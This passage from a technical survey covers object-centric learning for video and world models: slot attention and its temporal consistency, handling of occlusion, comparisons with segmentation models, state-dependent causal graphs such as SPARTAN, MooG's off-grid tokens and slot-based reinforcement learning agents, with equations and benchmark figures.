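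None of these steps is specific to objects. The incentive to find them comes from the decoder, which turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures according to the masks. Training compares the result with the original image. A short vector can presumably describe one compact object more easily than scattered pieces of several. Locatello and colleagues scored the slots with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well they group pixels that belong together. A perfect grouping scores 100 and a random one about 0. On simple computer-generated scenes of up to six solid shapes, slot attention scored 98.8, while a version with an ordinary network in place of slot attention scored 60.4.

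Reordering the starting slots reorders the results in the same way and changes nothing else. Any slot can therefore describe any object, and a user can add slots after training. This symmetry also means that the slots need different starting values, because two slots that started identical would have the same queries, get the same weights and stay identical. For the same reason, a slot's number carries no information about its contents.

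### From one frame to the next

If a network runs slot attention from scratch on every frame, an object in slot 3 in one frame may be in slot 5 in the next. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, measured this effect on YouTube-VIS, a set of YouTube clips with labelled object outlines. On single frames, a model that treated each frame separately scored 41.7, and a leading video model scored 41.9. When they scored whole clips, counting an object as correctly grouped only if it kept its slot, the video model fell to 32.1 and the frame-by-frame model to 12.1.

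That video model was SlotContrast, which Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, designed. It reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels, which makes slot learning workable on real footage. The slots from one frame serve as the starting slots for the next:

$$S_t = C(\mathbf h_t, \hat S_t), \qquad \hat S_{t+1} = P(S_t).$$

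Here $\mathbf h_t$ is the features of frame $t$, $C$ is slot attention starting from the predicted slots $\hat S_t$, and $P$ predicts the slots for the next frame. A slot that describes a dog in one frame gives high scores to the dog's features in the next, so it tends to stay on the dog.

SlotContrast also adds a consistency loss to its training. For slot $i$, the implemented version is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s^i_{t-1}, s^i_t)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s^i_{t-1}, s^k_t)/\tau)},$$

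where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the sum covers all the slots in all the videos that the network is processing together. Suppose there are only two slots, and slot 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to its own successor and 0.5 to the other slot's. The loss is about 0.02. If the two successors trade places, it rises to about 4.02. With this loss, the whole-video score for foreground objects rose from 49.7 to 69.3 on MOVi-C, a set of synthetic videos of household objects, but only from 35.3 to 38.0 on YouTube-VIS.

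Li and colleagues question whether the predictor contributes anything. When they removed it from SlotContrast and copied each frame's slots to the next, the model scored 33.0 instead of 32.1, a difference within the variation between training runs. They conclude that keeping slots in order is a matching problem. Their method finds new slots in every frame and pairs them with the old ones using the Hungarian algorithm, which chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference. It beat SlotContrast by 73.7 to 58.0 on one synthetic dataset and by 75.7 to 68.9 on another. On YouTube-VIS it scored slightly lower, 30.1 against 32.1, and varied much more between runs.

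They also report that when slots are copied forward, the best pairing always matches each slot with itself. This is weaker evidence that slots stay on the same object than it may seem, because a slot that gradually shifted from one dog to another would also resemble its previous state at every step.

A world model that plans ahead has no new frame to match its slots to, so it has to predict them. Steadier slots can make this easier. Manasyan and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the slots for ten further frames of MOVi-C. The predicted masks scored 63.8 with SlotContrast's slots and 50.7 with slots trained only on reconstruction. On MOVi-E, which has more objects and a moving camera, the two kinds of slots scored the same.

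To predict an object's motion, a slot also has to represent its velocity. Reconstructing the current frame requires the object's colour and shape, but hardly its velocity. Baek, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dreamweaver*, therefore trained a slot model to predict later frames, and found that its slots also represented direction and speed. They tested it on simple shapes and say it isn't yet applicable to highly complex scenes.

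### Why the order of slots matters

Suppose slot 1 holds a red block at position 2 and slot 2 holds a blue block at position 5. An agent moves the block in slot 1 one place to the right, so the positions should become (3, 5). If the slots swap objects in the next frame, the network outputs (5, 3). If the agent then repeats its command to slot 1, it moves the blue block. A goal attached to slot 1 would also apply to the blue block.

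The swap also disrupts training, because a model that correctly predicted (3, 5) would have a squared error of $(3-5)^2 + (5-3)^2 = 8$, and training would push it away from the right answer.

This is the action-binding problem. One solution is to reserve a permanent slot for every object that could appear. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, tried this on scenes of five blocks drawn from a larger library. The method used 8.1 gigabytes of memory with 20 possible blocks and ran out of memory with 30. Their alternative has slots only for the blocks that are present. A second attention step directs each action to the slot that holds its object, and the training loss aligns the slots before comparing them. With 20 possible blocks, this method used 3.7 gigabytes.

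Other designs put the objects in order before predicting anything. *Unsupervised Object-Based Transition Models for 3D Partially Observable Environments* (Creswell, Kabra and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that extracts ten object vectors from each image and has a memory with 12 places for them. An alignment module assigns each vector to a place, and the memory records objects that leave the view. The module learns from predicted motion as well as appearance. The paths of two similar balls can show which is which after a collision, when their appearance may not be enough.

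### Where slots fail

A model trained on reconstruction tends to use every slot, because each extra slot can reduce the error a little. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026) explain in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* that a single object is then spread over several slots. Manasyan and colleagues saw the same tendency on MOVi-C, where a model trained only on reconstruction used nearly the same number of slots however many objects a video contained. With the consistency loss, the number of active slots followed the true count more closely. Moon and colleagues instead start training with a few slots and add more where the reconstruction is still poor.

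The number of slots is a problem because someone usually has to choose it in advance. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes two opposite failures, splitting objects and merging them. SlotContrast used 15 slots for MOVi-E, where a scene can hold 23 objects, so at least eight objects in such a scene have no slot of their own. *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023) reports that when its method has too many slots, the extra ones may capture unimportant detail along edges.

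Some newer methods merge or switch off slots that seem redundant based on the current frame. That frame looks the same whether a person is hidden behind a bus or was never there. According to Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, these methods therefore release the slot that holds the hidden person's identity.

Keeping the slot doesn't solve the problem of hidden objects either. Nguyen and colleagues show a clip in which a capsized kayak hides the kayaker. The kayaker's slot drifts onto the hull, and when the kayaker reappears, a different slot takes over. The weighted mean helps explain this. When a slot's object is out of sight, the slot might get only 0.01 of one feature and 0.03 of another, but dividing by the total turns these into 0.25 and 0.75, so the slot receives a full-sized update from features unrelated to its object.

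Freezing the slot while its object is hidden would stop this drift, but the decoder would still use the slot to reconstruct whatever is visible. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give each slot an activation $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that controls both:

$$s_t = \alpha_t\,\tilde s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,s_{t-1}, \qquad A_k = \frac{\alpha_k e^{z_k}}{\sum_j \alpha_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In the first formula, $\tilde s_t$ is the update that slot attention proposes. In the second, $z_k$ is slot $k$'s score at one location in the decoder, and $A_k$ is the slot's share of the reconstruction there. The network estimates $\alpha$ from the proposed update and a memory of the slot's history, without labels for when an object is visible.

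The activation has to get very close to zero. If it stays at 0.1 for ten frames, only about 35% ($0.9^{10}$) of the slot's original vector remains in the mixture, compared with 90% if it stays at 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues report large gains on long videos with heavy occlusion.

Keeping a slot on an object that disappears completely and comes back is still far from solved. Manasyan and colleagues collected 60 MOVi-C videos in which this happens. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by an object's true outline and its best-matching slot, divided by the total area the two cover. SlotContrast averaged 21% on the hidden objects, against 16% for a model trained only on reconstruction. Li and colleagues' matching method can't recognize an object as the same one when it reappears.

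Slots can also settle on image areas that do not correspond to individual objects. This is partly because the pretrained features distinguish kinds of objects better than individual objects of the same kind. Manasyan and colleagues found that these features grouped several people or dogs together, as well as matching body parts, such as heads or legs, across different individuals. Adding a small network to adapt the features raised the score from 33.7 to 38.0 on YouTube-VIS and from 75.3 to 82.9 on MOVi-E, but some of SlotContrast's masks still spill into the background.

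It may be unclear how to divide liquids and crowds into slots. When someone pours water from a jug into two glasses, the water could reasonably have one slot, two or three, and the best choice may change during pouring. If a whole crowd shares one slot, the model loses track of each person, but if each person gets a slot, a model with seven slots quickly runs out. Manasyan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly control how finely their model divides a scene. The usual scores help little, because they measure agreement with annotators' outlines, which are assumed to be correct, and the standard videos show mainly separate, countable things.

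### Real video and the challenge from segmentation models

SlotContrast's results on YouTube-VIS show how far slot learning had come by the start of 2025. The table gives the scores that Manasyan and colleagues report for whole clips. In the last two rows, a slot model finds the objects in the first frame, and SAM 2, a general segmentation model trained on labelled video, then tracks them.

| Method | Grouping of foreground pixels | Overlap with true outlines |
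|---|---|---|
| STEVE | 15 | 19.1 |
| VideoSAUR | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| VideoSAUR with newer image features | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| SlotContrast | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| Reconstruction-only slots, then SAM 2 | 43.5 | 40.9 |
| SlotContrast, then SAM 2 | 46.3 | 43.7 |

When Li and colleagues trained SlotContrast themselves, they got 36.3 and 29.9, so small differences between methods may not mean much. *Occam's Razor* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SlotContrast's consistency loss as the cornerstone of the best video methods, but replaces it with a design that learns consistency from reconstruction alone. The paper reports new best results for discovering and recognising objects in video.

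But the last two rows of the table suggest a more basic challenge. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models have largely achieved the goal of slot learning. In its approach, a segmentation model outlines every object in an image, and an ordinary image encoder then turns each cut-out object into its own vector. This works for any number of objects. On still frames from MOVi-E, a segmentation model called HQES scored 87.2 for grouping and 63.8 for overlap, although it had never trained on MOVi. The best slot method, which had trained on MOVi, scored 71.1 and 29.9.

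Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether isolating objects helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with such backgrounds, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 83.6% to 92.1% with masks from a slot model and to 96.0% with masks from HQES. Both results with masks relied on the correct answer to choose which mask to classify. When the system chose the mask without the answer, accuracy with HQES fell to 86.8%. On another test, ImageNet-9, it scored 88.6%, compared with 91.9% for a classifier given the whole picture. They accept that selecting the relevant object remains a key challenge.

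HQES learned from human-drawn outlines and the slot models did not, which could make the comparison unfair. But Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to keep object-centric learning unsupervised when labelled data are available, and they note that infants also learn from motion, depth and other cues. Their position seems right for someone who just wants a working world model. Learning without labels still matters for footage unlike anything people have outlined.

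Video raises a stronger objection, because outlines in separate frames do not show which object is which. SAM 2 can follow an object once it has an outline, but in Manasyan and colleagues' test it received outlines only for the first frame. Its overlap was 46.3 for objects present at the start and 7.8 for those that appeared later. SlotContrast discovers and tracks objects together, so it is not restricted to objects outlined in the first frame. SAM 2's restriction comes from the test set-up, however, and a system could run a segmentation model again whenever a new object appeared. It would then have to determine whether it had seen that object before, which is also difficult for slot models.

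The evidence that slots help planning is also mixed. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) found that planning improved with slot quality up to a point, but that a model using fixed patches was about as robust to changes in appearance as one using slots.

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding an object's outline from describing what is inside it, two tasks that this dispute tends to conflate. They connected several slot models to language models and asked questions about still images. The slots almost always did worse than the patch features they were made from. The gap was especially large when the system had to locate an object from a description. With one language model, patches scored 65.5 on a standard test of this, and the best slot method scored 43.9. Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 did not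 close the gap on the question-answering tests.

They then kept a slot model's masks but replaced each slot vector with the plain average of the patch features under its mask. For FT-DINO with seven slots, this raised a simple classifier's accuracy at naming the object from 49.1% to 61.2%, and the score on MME, a broad test of questions about images, from 1,436 to 1,614. The loss therefore came partly from how slot attention computes its vectors. The quality of the masks also mattered, because averaging under an older slot model's worse masks gave an MME score of 1,537.

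A world model could therefore get object outlines from a segmentation model and describe each object by averaging its patch features, without slot attention. It would still need a way to link objects from one frame to the next. Dey and colleagues used only still images, so their results don't show whether averaged features would recognize a kayaker who comes back into view.

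## Deciding which objects influence each other at each moment

A slot that tracks a billiard ball gives a world model a lasting variable for that ball. To predict the ball's next position, the model also needs the relevant inputs, such as the state of a ball about to hit it, and can ignore the other balls. The set of relevant inputs changes from moment to moment. Fixed cells largely avoid this difficulty because a cell always has the same neighbours.

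### A collision on the ring

Suppose the ring of eight cells holds two blocks, A and B, one moving and one resting. The moving block advances one cell per step until the resting block is directly in front of it. It then stops and passes its motion to the other block, which leaves its cell one step later.

In the region description, each cell has one of three values: 0 for empty, R for a resting block and M for a moving one. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so the causal graph has three arrows into each cell, or 24 per step, and they are the same at every step. In the entity description, each block has a variable for its position and motion. A block's next state always depends on its current state, but it depends on the other block's state only when the two collide.

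| Step $t$ | By region: $x_0$ to $x_7$ | Block A | Block B | Arrows between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 M 0 0 R 0 0 | cell 2, moving | cell 5, resting | none |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 M R 0 0 | cell 4, moving | cell 5, resting | both ways |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 R M 0 0 | cell 4, resting | cell 5, moving | none |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 R 0 M 0 | cell 4, resting | cell 6, moving | none |
| 9 | 0 0 0 M R 0 0 0 | cell 4, resting | cell 3, moving | both ways |

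The next collision comes at step 16, so the blocks influence each other at one step in seven. A single graph for all times would still have to connect them permanently. For ten objects that can all collide, it would need 90 arrows, even when nothing is touching. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros" and points out that such a graph needs an arrow wherever one object could influence another, however unlikely that is.

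With cells, the graph is fixed and every arrow is short, but a collision appears only as a pattern of values, an M to the left of an R. With entities, the nodes persist, but the arrows between them have to change. The advantage of cells depends on influence passing between neighbours. If a driver brakes for a car 100 metres ahead, the graph needs an arrow that skips many cells.

### Graphs that depend on the state

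A state-dependent graph, written $G(s)$, can have different arrows for each state $s$ of the world. Whether it has an arrow from B to A depends on whether A's next state would differ if B were different. The table uses the simplest comparison, which is to take B away. If $f_A(s)$ is A's next state, then

$$(B \to A) \in G(s) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f_A(s) \neq f_A(s \text{ without } B).$$

At step 2, A stops, but without B it would have moved on to cell 5, so there is an arrow. At step 3, the blocks are still next to each other, but each does what it would have done alone.

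Whether an arrow disappears depends on which states we compare and on the length of a time step. If we allowed B to be in any cell, moving or resting, some state of B would always change what A does next, so the arrow from B to A would never disappear. If a camera recorded only every seventh step, there would be a collision between every pair of successive frames, and a model of that video would always need both arrows.

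The matching idea in probability is context-specific independence, which means that two variables are independent in some states but not in others. Let $L$ be the set of states in which the cell ahead of the moving block is empty. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the blocks' current states and $a'$ for A's next state, we have

$$p(a' \mid a, b) = p(a' \mid a) \quad \text{for every state in } L,$$

although the equation fails for the full set of states. Pitis and colleagues call the causal model that holds within such a set a local causal model. Their example is a robot with two arms, which can touch but are usually too far apart to affect each other. The set has to leave both variables some room to vary. If $L$ contained only states with B resting in cell 5, B would be a constant, and the arrow from B would vanish for a trivial reason. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*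 (2025) treats a similar case, in which one link is active in one state of a system and inactive in another, and combines the results in a single labelled graph.

Local independence also lets researchers create new training data by recombining existing records. Suppose one record shows A moving from cell 2 to cell 3 while B rests in cell 5, and another shows A moving from 6 to 7 while B rests in cell 3. Exchanging the B halves gives two new records. In one, A moves from 6 to 7 while B rests in 5, as would really happen. In the other, A moves into cell 3 while B rests there, which is impossible. Pitis and colleagues therefore accept a new record only if its parts are still independent after the exchange. With $n$ records of $m$ independent parts there are up to $n^m$ combinations, so a thousand records of two separate balls could yield as many as a million. The researchers found that the extra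 data substantially improved agents that learn by trial and error.

### Distance, full attention and inferred edges

The simplest way to get a changing graph is to link objects that are close together, as the particle simulators do. On the ring, this rule would link the blocks at steps 2 and 3, although influence occurs only at step 2. Traffic is a harder case. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) note in *SPARTAN* that a car far ahead may affect a driver while a nearby one in the opposite lane does not.

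With full attention, the network determines which objects influence each other. *RigidFormer* (2026), a simulator for rigid objects, represents each object as one vector, and every vector can draw on all the others with weights that the network recomputes at each step. Nothing requires the network to treat any two objects as unconnected. RigidFormer matches or beats simulators that need surface meshes, and it ran at 83.6 frames per second, compared with 3.0 for FIGNet.

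Earlier work tried to infer the connections from motion. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (2018) describes an encoder that watches several objects move and assigns each pair a type of edge, and a decoder that uses those edges to predict the motion. One type can mean "no edge", and in one experiment this type had a prior probability of 0.91 to favour sparse graphs. The method recovered the true graphs of simulated systems well, but during training it assumed that each graph stayed the same throughout a sequence. As *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, a later dynamic version lets the edge types differ at each time step. *Dynamic Inference on Graphs using Structured Transition Models* (2022) takes a similar approach with two edge types, active and inactive.

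### Removing arrows that prediction does not need

Pitis and colleagues took their local graphs from a transformer's attention weights, keeping only the weights above a threshold. Lei and colleagues argue that this works only in simple settings. Soft attention adds up values multiplied by their weights, so an object with a small weight can supply all the useful information. Suppose the network gives object C a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and object B a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. The sum is 1 and comes entirely from B, but a threshold of 0.5 would keep C and drop B.

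SPARTAN replaces these soft weights with gates that are either open or closed. At each layer, the gate that lets object $i$ receive information from object $j$ opens with probability $\sigma(\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_j)$. Here $\mathbf q_i$ and $\mathbf k_j$ are a query and a key, as in slot attention, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate blocks the information completely. The queries and keys depend on the current state, so the graph of open gates does too.

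Information can also travel indirectly. B might send information to C in the first layer, and C to A in the second, without any gate from B to A being open. If $E^{(\ell)}$ is the table of open gates in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which lets every object keep its own information, then

$$\bar E = (E^{(L)} + I)\cdots(E^{(2)} + I)(E^{(1)} + I)$$

counts the routes from each object to every other. SPARTAN draws an arrow wherever there is at least one route. Training then solves

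$$\min\ \mathbb E\,|\bar E| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\text{prediction error}] \le \tau,$$

where $|\bar E|$ is the total number of routes and $\tau$ is the error of a fully connected model. The network can thus close a gate only if it still predicts about as well as it would with every gate open. A plain penalty on arrows is riskier, since too large a penalty removes them all.

Lei and colleagues tested this on a version of Pong, CREATE (a simulated world of balls, walls, ladders and cannons) and recordings of real traffic. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and with a model that learns one graph for all times. In the table, graph error is the average number of changes needed to turn the learned graph into the reference graph. Lower is better for every measure shown.

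| Test | SPARTAN | Transformer | One graph for all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: graph error | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| Pong: prediction error | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| CREATE: graph error | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| CREATE: prediction error | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Traffic: graph error | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |
| Traffic: prediction error | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

In Pong, the transformer predicted almost as well as SPARTAN but had about four times the graph error. For example, its graph wrongly included an arrow from the score to the ball. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that a model's graph is right. The comparison even favoured the transformer, because Lei and colleagues chose the attention threshold that gave it the best graph, which requires knowing the correct graph already. The reference graphs for Pong and CREATE came from the simulators, while those for traffic came from human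 judgements, which Lei and colleagues describe as subjective.

The researchers also removed objects that had no influence on the one being predicted. In CREATE, this changed the transformer's error by 138% and the single-graph model's by 74%, while SPARTAN's changed less than either. In Pong, where the arrows in the graph stay mostly the same, the single-graph model's error changed by only 22%, compared with 1,140% for the transformer. Part of these changes may come from the unfamiliar look of a scene with something missing. In the two simulated worlds, the researchers also gave SPARTAN the outline of every object, an advantage that a model of raw video lacks. They have not proved that the method finds the true graph when the number of objects varies.

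### What the changing arrows make it possible to learn

Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, used sparse attention to recover hidden properties such as mass. Suppose ball A hits ball B. Both balls' new velocities depend on both masses, so the collision alone gives no way to separate the two. If A later hits C, that collision depends on the masses of A and C. The only mass the two collisions share is A's:

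$$\{m_A, m_B\} \cap \{m_A, m_C\} = \{m_A\}.$$

A single graph for all times connects every mass to every ball, so it loses this information. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that, under further conditions that include enough variation in the data, a model with the sparsest state-dependent graphs can separate the masses whenever such intersections isolate each mass.

One test used five colliding balls. A model with one fixed graph did not recover any ball's mass separately, while the sparse transformer recovered the masses well. An ordinary transformer also did well in this test, perhaps because its attention already tends to concentrate on a few objects, but only the sparse transformer succeeded in all four test worlds.

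A model can also benefit from arrows that are only partly right. *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that works from images and learns by reinforcement which pairs of objects to connect at each step. In the test world, heavier objects can push lighter ones but not the reverse. With three objects, the network found only about 40% of the true arrows. When an object was being pushed, 85% of the arrows the network drew pointed from heavy to light, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Over all steps the figure was 74%, and the network also drew arrows when nothing was interacting. These figures are averages over only two training runs.

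Even so, the model generally predicted better than networks that connect everything, especially over ten steps. Replacing its chosen arrows with random ones lowered ten-step accuracy by 8.45 percentage points, but lowered one-step accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Training or testing on single steps therefore gives little indication of whether the arrows are correct.

### From attention to causation

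*HCLSM* does not establish its claim that the edge weights in its graph network reveal which objects influence which. The model was trained on videos of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, with no true graph for comparison, and the paper acknowledges that the weights were never checked against real causes. A separate matrix meant to hold the causal graph ended up with no arrows because the penalty on arrows drove all its weights to zero.

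Reading causes from this model has two further problems. It spread each of three objects over about ten slots, so many of its edges presumably connect parts of the same object. With exactly ten slots per object, 270 of the 870 ordered pairs of slots would lie within a single object. The matrix was also barred from containing loops. That rule suits a graph whose arrows run from one time step to the next, but here the same slots serve as both causes and effects, so an arrow from A to B would rule out one from B to A. The matrix therefore could not have represented the collision on the ring, where each block changes the other.

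Attention often goes to real causes. In RigidFormer, objects in contact received 1.96 times as much attention as objects that stayed well apart on one dataset, and 1.78 and 1.28 times as much on two others. Touching objects are also close together, but the ratios were still 1.59, 1.75 and 1.22 when pairs at equal distances were compared. Over the full length of the simulations, however, the ratio was only 1.12 to 1.24. The *RigidFormer* paper describes these results as correlations. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a video model. When a hand moves an object, the deeper layers attend more to the hand than to the background, but the paper cautions that attention is only an indirect measure of what the network computes.

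Claims like these conflate a fact about the network with a fact about the world. Researchers can test whether the network uses B to predict A by cutting the connection or altering B's vector and seeing whether the prediction changes. To test whether B affects A, they must change B itself or rely on assumptions that make such an experiment unnecessary. A ball and its shadow move together, so a network could predict a collision from the shadow alone. Cutting that connection would ruin the prediction, but moving the lamp would shift the shadow without changing the collision.

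Hidden common causes create the same problem. If two cars stop at a traffic light that the model doesn't represent, one car's braking helps to predict the other's, even if neither driver is watching the other car. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which predicts the future of object slots, allows for such hidden causes and calls the links it learns predictive dependencies. Other papers use "causal" more loosely. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) equates causal objects with those relevant to the task. In one game shown in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), every object gets a high causality score, so the scores cannot show which object affects which.

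### When an intervention changes the graph

A graph that correctly records which objects influenced each other may be wrong for a counterfactual. Suppose someone lifts block A off the ring at step 2, just before it passes its motion to B. The recorded graph has an arrow from A to B at that step, and a model that keeps that arrow will set B moving although nothing has hit it. Orujlu and colleagues discuss the same problem with a ball that someone picks up before a collision. They solve it by recomputing the arrows at every step after the intervention.

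*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to planning. The proposed model infers properties such as mass and friction from what a robot has already seen, holds them fixed, and builds a new graph for each action the robot might take. If the robot pushes a red block into a blue one, the graph has an arrow from red to blue. If it picks up the red block instead, the graph may not have that arrow. The paper gives the design and a plan for experiments, but no results yet.

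They also prove when recorded data can stand in for an intervention. Besides some technical assumptions, the record has to include everything that influenced the choice of action, and the action has to have been tried in similar situations. The first condition fails if, for example, half of all blocks are too heavy to push and a human operator pushes only those with a "light" label that the camera can't see. Every push in the recordings then succeeds, but a robot that pushed blocks at random would fail half the time. If the operator never pulls a block, the second condition fails for pulling, and the recordings contain no direct evidence of what a pull would do.

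SPARTAN has a similar limit. It adapts to a changed world by adjusting a single vector that represents the change, and Lei and colleagues expect that entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, might have no matching vector. When the change was one from training, five recorded sequences were often enough for SPARTAN to adapt. It also adapted better than the other models to new combinations of familiar changes.

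Data that meet both of Yang and colleagues' conditions cannot always show what would have happened to the same block under a different action. Suppose that pushing from the left and pushing from the right each succeed with half of all blocks. The same blocks might move either way, or each block might move only when pushed from one particular side. Switching sides after a failure never helps in the first case and always helps in the second, but if each block is pushed only once, the data are the same in both. Yang and colleagues' model chooses between such possibilities by assuming that the same mass, friction and chance disturbances apply whichever action the robot takes, so its predictions depend on how well it has represented those hidden conditions.

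## Experiments that compare grid-bound and tracked representations

A model can use changing arrows between objects only if it has variables for those objects. Ideally, an experiment to test whether such variables are worth having would compare two models with the same data, size, training objective and planner, differing only in whether their variables attach to fixed regions or tracked objects. Few published comparisons come close. Most also change something else, which often accounts for part of the result.

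### Tokens that can leave the grid

*Moving Off-the-Grid* (van Steenkiste, Zoran and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the closest comparisons. It introduces MooG, a video network with 1,024 vectors, or tokens, that are not tied to particular places in the image. A token does not have to describe a whole object, as a slot is meant to, and can settle on any small piece of the scene, such as part of a sleeve. This makes MooG's tokens more like the particles of a simulator.

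The network repeats a loop of prediction and correction for every frame. Let $z^c_{t-1}$ be the tokens after frame $t-1$. Before the next frame arrives, a predictor $P$ estimates what the tokens should become:

$$z^p_t = z^c_{t-1} + P(z^c_{t-1}).$$

A decoder then has to draw frame $t$ from these predicted tokens alone. It takes each pixel's coordinates as a query and gets the colour from the tokens that match. Training reduces the squared difference between this drawing and the real frame. Only then does a corrector $C$ bring in the new frame, in the form of a grid of image features $F_t$:

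$$z^c_t = z^p_t + C(F_t, z^p_t).$$

Each predicted token is a query that selects the features relevant to it. If a token describes the handle of a cup that moves 10 pixels to the right per frame, the predictor can shift the handle's expected position by 10 pixels so the query matches features near the new position. The corrector then removes the remaining error.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues mapped which pixels drew on each MooG token and found that each token stayed on the same piece of the scene as that piece moved. This continued for 36 frames, although the training clips had only eight. The training objective does not require this tracking. The network could have given each token a fixed region of the image, as a grid-based version did.

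They compared MooG with two grid versions of equal capacity. One processes each frame separately, and the other, the recurrent grid, also carries information from frame to frame. For the "frozen" scores below, they trained each video network without labels, fixed its weights, and trained a second network, the readout, to extract the answers. For the "end to end" scores, they trained both networks together on the labelled task. The labels came from the synthetic MOVi-E videos, and they tested on real footage (DAVIS and Waymo) without further training. The table also includes VideoMAE v2 G, a grid model with about a billion parameters, whereas MooG has fewer than 35 million.

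| Test | MooG, frozen | Recurrent grid, frozen | VideoMAE v2 G, frozen | MooG, end to end | Recurrent grid, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking points, MOVi-E | 0.839 | 0.778 | 0.822 | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| Tracking points, DAVIS | 0.687 | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Tracking boxes, MOVi-E | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.793 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
| Tracking boxes, Waymo | 0.730 | 0.629 | 0.708 | 0.719 | 0.675 |
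| Depth error, MOVi-E (lower is better) | 0.0359 | 0.0443 | 0.0311 | 0.0263 | 0.0233 |

With frozen features, MooG beat the recurrent grid on every test. The readout for a frozen grid has to work out which variable to read next, much like someone following the block on the ring through its cells. End-to-end training lets the grid network arrange its features to make this easier. With that training, the recurrent grid did slightly better than MooG on the three MOVi-E tests, matched it on DAVIS, and did worse only on Waymo.

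In the end-to-end tests on DAVIS, the grid that processed each frame separately scored only 0.644. Carrying information between frames raised the score by 0.135, and freeing the tokens from the grid added nothing. A grid layout evidently does not stop a network from learning to track. MooG's layout seems to make tracking information easier to extract from a network not trained to track, which would help a designer who wants to attach new goals to a finished world model.

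VideoMAE v2 G, a grid model with about 30 times as many parameters as MooG and large-scale pretraining, matched or beat MooG on three of the five frozen tests. A smaller version of VideoMAE with about 80 million parameters tracked points clearly worse than MooG, scoring 0.681 on MOVi-E and 0.434 on DAVIS.

Even the comparison at equal capacity changes more than the tokens, because neither grid version has MooG's predictor. The simpler grid version learns to reconstruct the frame it has just received. Van Steenkiste and colleagues report that MooG's features became considerably worse when they trained it to do this instead of predicting the frame before receiving it. Part of MooG's advantage with frozen features may therefore come from learning to predict. A grid model with the same loop of prediction and correction would help separate the effect of prediction from that of the tokens.

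MooG's tracking also gets worse over longer clips. A slightly larger version, trained end to end, matched the specialist point tracker TAPIR over eight frames of DAVIS (0.824 against 0.823), but scored lower over the full clips (0.510 against 0.580). Van Steenkiste and colleagues also report that MooG performs poorly on tasks that depend more on meaning, which they attribute to its simple objective and short prediction horizon.

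### One token for a whole trajectory

*One Trajectory, One Token* (2025) takes the idea further by tracking all the objects in a video, and their parts, and compressing each track into a single token of fixed size, however long the track lasts. For a clip of 16 frames with 196 patches each, a separate token for every patch would give 3,136 tokens. If the clip contains 40 tracked parts, this method needs only 40. Existing tracking systems miss objects that appear midway through a video, so the method uses a new one built for the purpose.

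The tokens then depend on a tracker that stays outside the training process. In *TrajTok*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier pipeline as slow and note that it is not differentiable, so errors on the final task cannot improve the tracking. Their network learns to propose trajectories itself, and training on a task can therefore change how it groups the video.

Both methods are designed for understanding videos. To predict the next moment, a world model needs each object's current state, which a token summarising a whole path does not directly provide. The methods therefore support using tracked entities to describe a recording compactly, but give little evidence about prediction or planning.

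### Agents that learn from slots

Reinforcement learning experiments test whether slots help an agent act. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2025) trained a slot-based world model and an agent that learned from sequences of slots the model predicted. They compared SOLD with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading agents that compress each image into one undivided state. They also built a version of SOLD with an ordinary image network in place of its slot encoder and decoder.

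In four of the eight simulated robot tasks, the target is the red or reddest object, which the robot has to reach, push or pick up. In the other four, the target is the odd one out, so the robot has to compare the objects with one another. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

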